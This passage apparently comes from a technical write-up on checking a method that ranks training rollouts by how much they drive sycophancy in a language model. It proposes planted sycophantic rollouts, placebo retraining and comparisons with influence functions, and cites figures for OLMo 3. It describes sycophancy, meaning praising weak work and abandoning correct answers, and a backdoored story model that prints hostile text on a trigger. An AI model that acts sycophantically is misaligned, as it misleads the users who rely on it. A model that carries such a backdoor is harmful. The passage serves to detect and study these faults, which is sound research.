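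Planted examples test the whole scoring procedure. The developer adds known sycophantic rollouts to the log, without training on them, and checks where they rank. Some should praise weak work and others should abandon correct answers, since a direction may detect only one kind of sycophancy. The developer should not have used any of them to compute the direction. The vampire experiment shows why the developer must also plant honest rollouts from the same source. If another model writes the sycophantic rollouts but none of the honest ones, a direction that responds to that model's style will appear to pass.

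Kowal and colleagues ran a related test on a 33-million-parameter story model trained to print hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They looked for features that had emerged during this training, without using knowledge of the trigger, and ranked the training examples by Concept Influence on those features. The best set of features had an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for chance. This was an easy case, because half of the examples contained the trigger and the hostile text was obvious.

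Comparing the direction with a gradient method takes more computation, but a sample of rollouts is enough. At the speed Kowal and colleagues measured, an influence function needs about 20 minutes for 1,000 rollouts, plus the time to estimate the curvature. The sample should come from the whole ranking, since scores among the top rollouts alone would vary too little. The developer should also rank the sample by gradient size and by word overlap with the target response. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a standard word-overlap score matched or beat influence methods at tracing where a model had learned facts. If word overlap explains the gradient ranking, that ranking's agreement with the direction adds little evidence.

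Retraining is the most expensive check, and it also needs a placebo. The developer can retrain once with a corrected grader in the environment that the sycophancy direction ranks highest, and once with the same kind of change in an environment that only a placebo ranks highest. Both runs should be repeated on several seeds. The evaluation should separately measure how often the model praises weak drafts, yields when the user only expresses doubt, and yields when the user names a wrong answer. For OLMo 3, preference training raised sycophancy by 20 percentage points on a test where the user only expressed doubt, but by only 3 on one where the user named a wrong answer.
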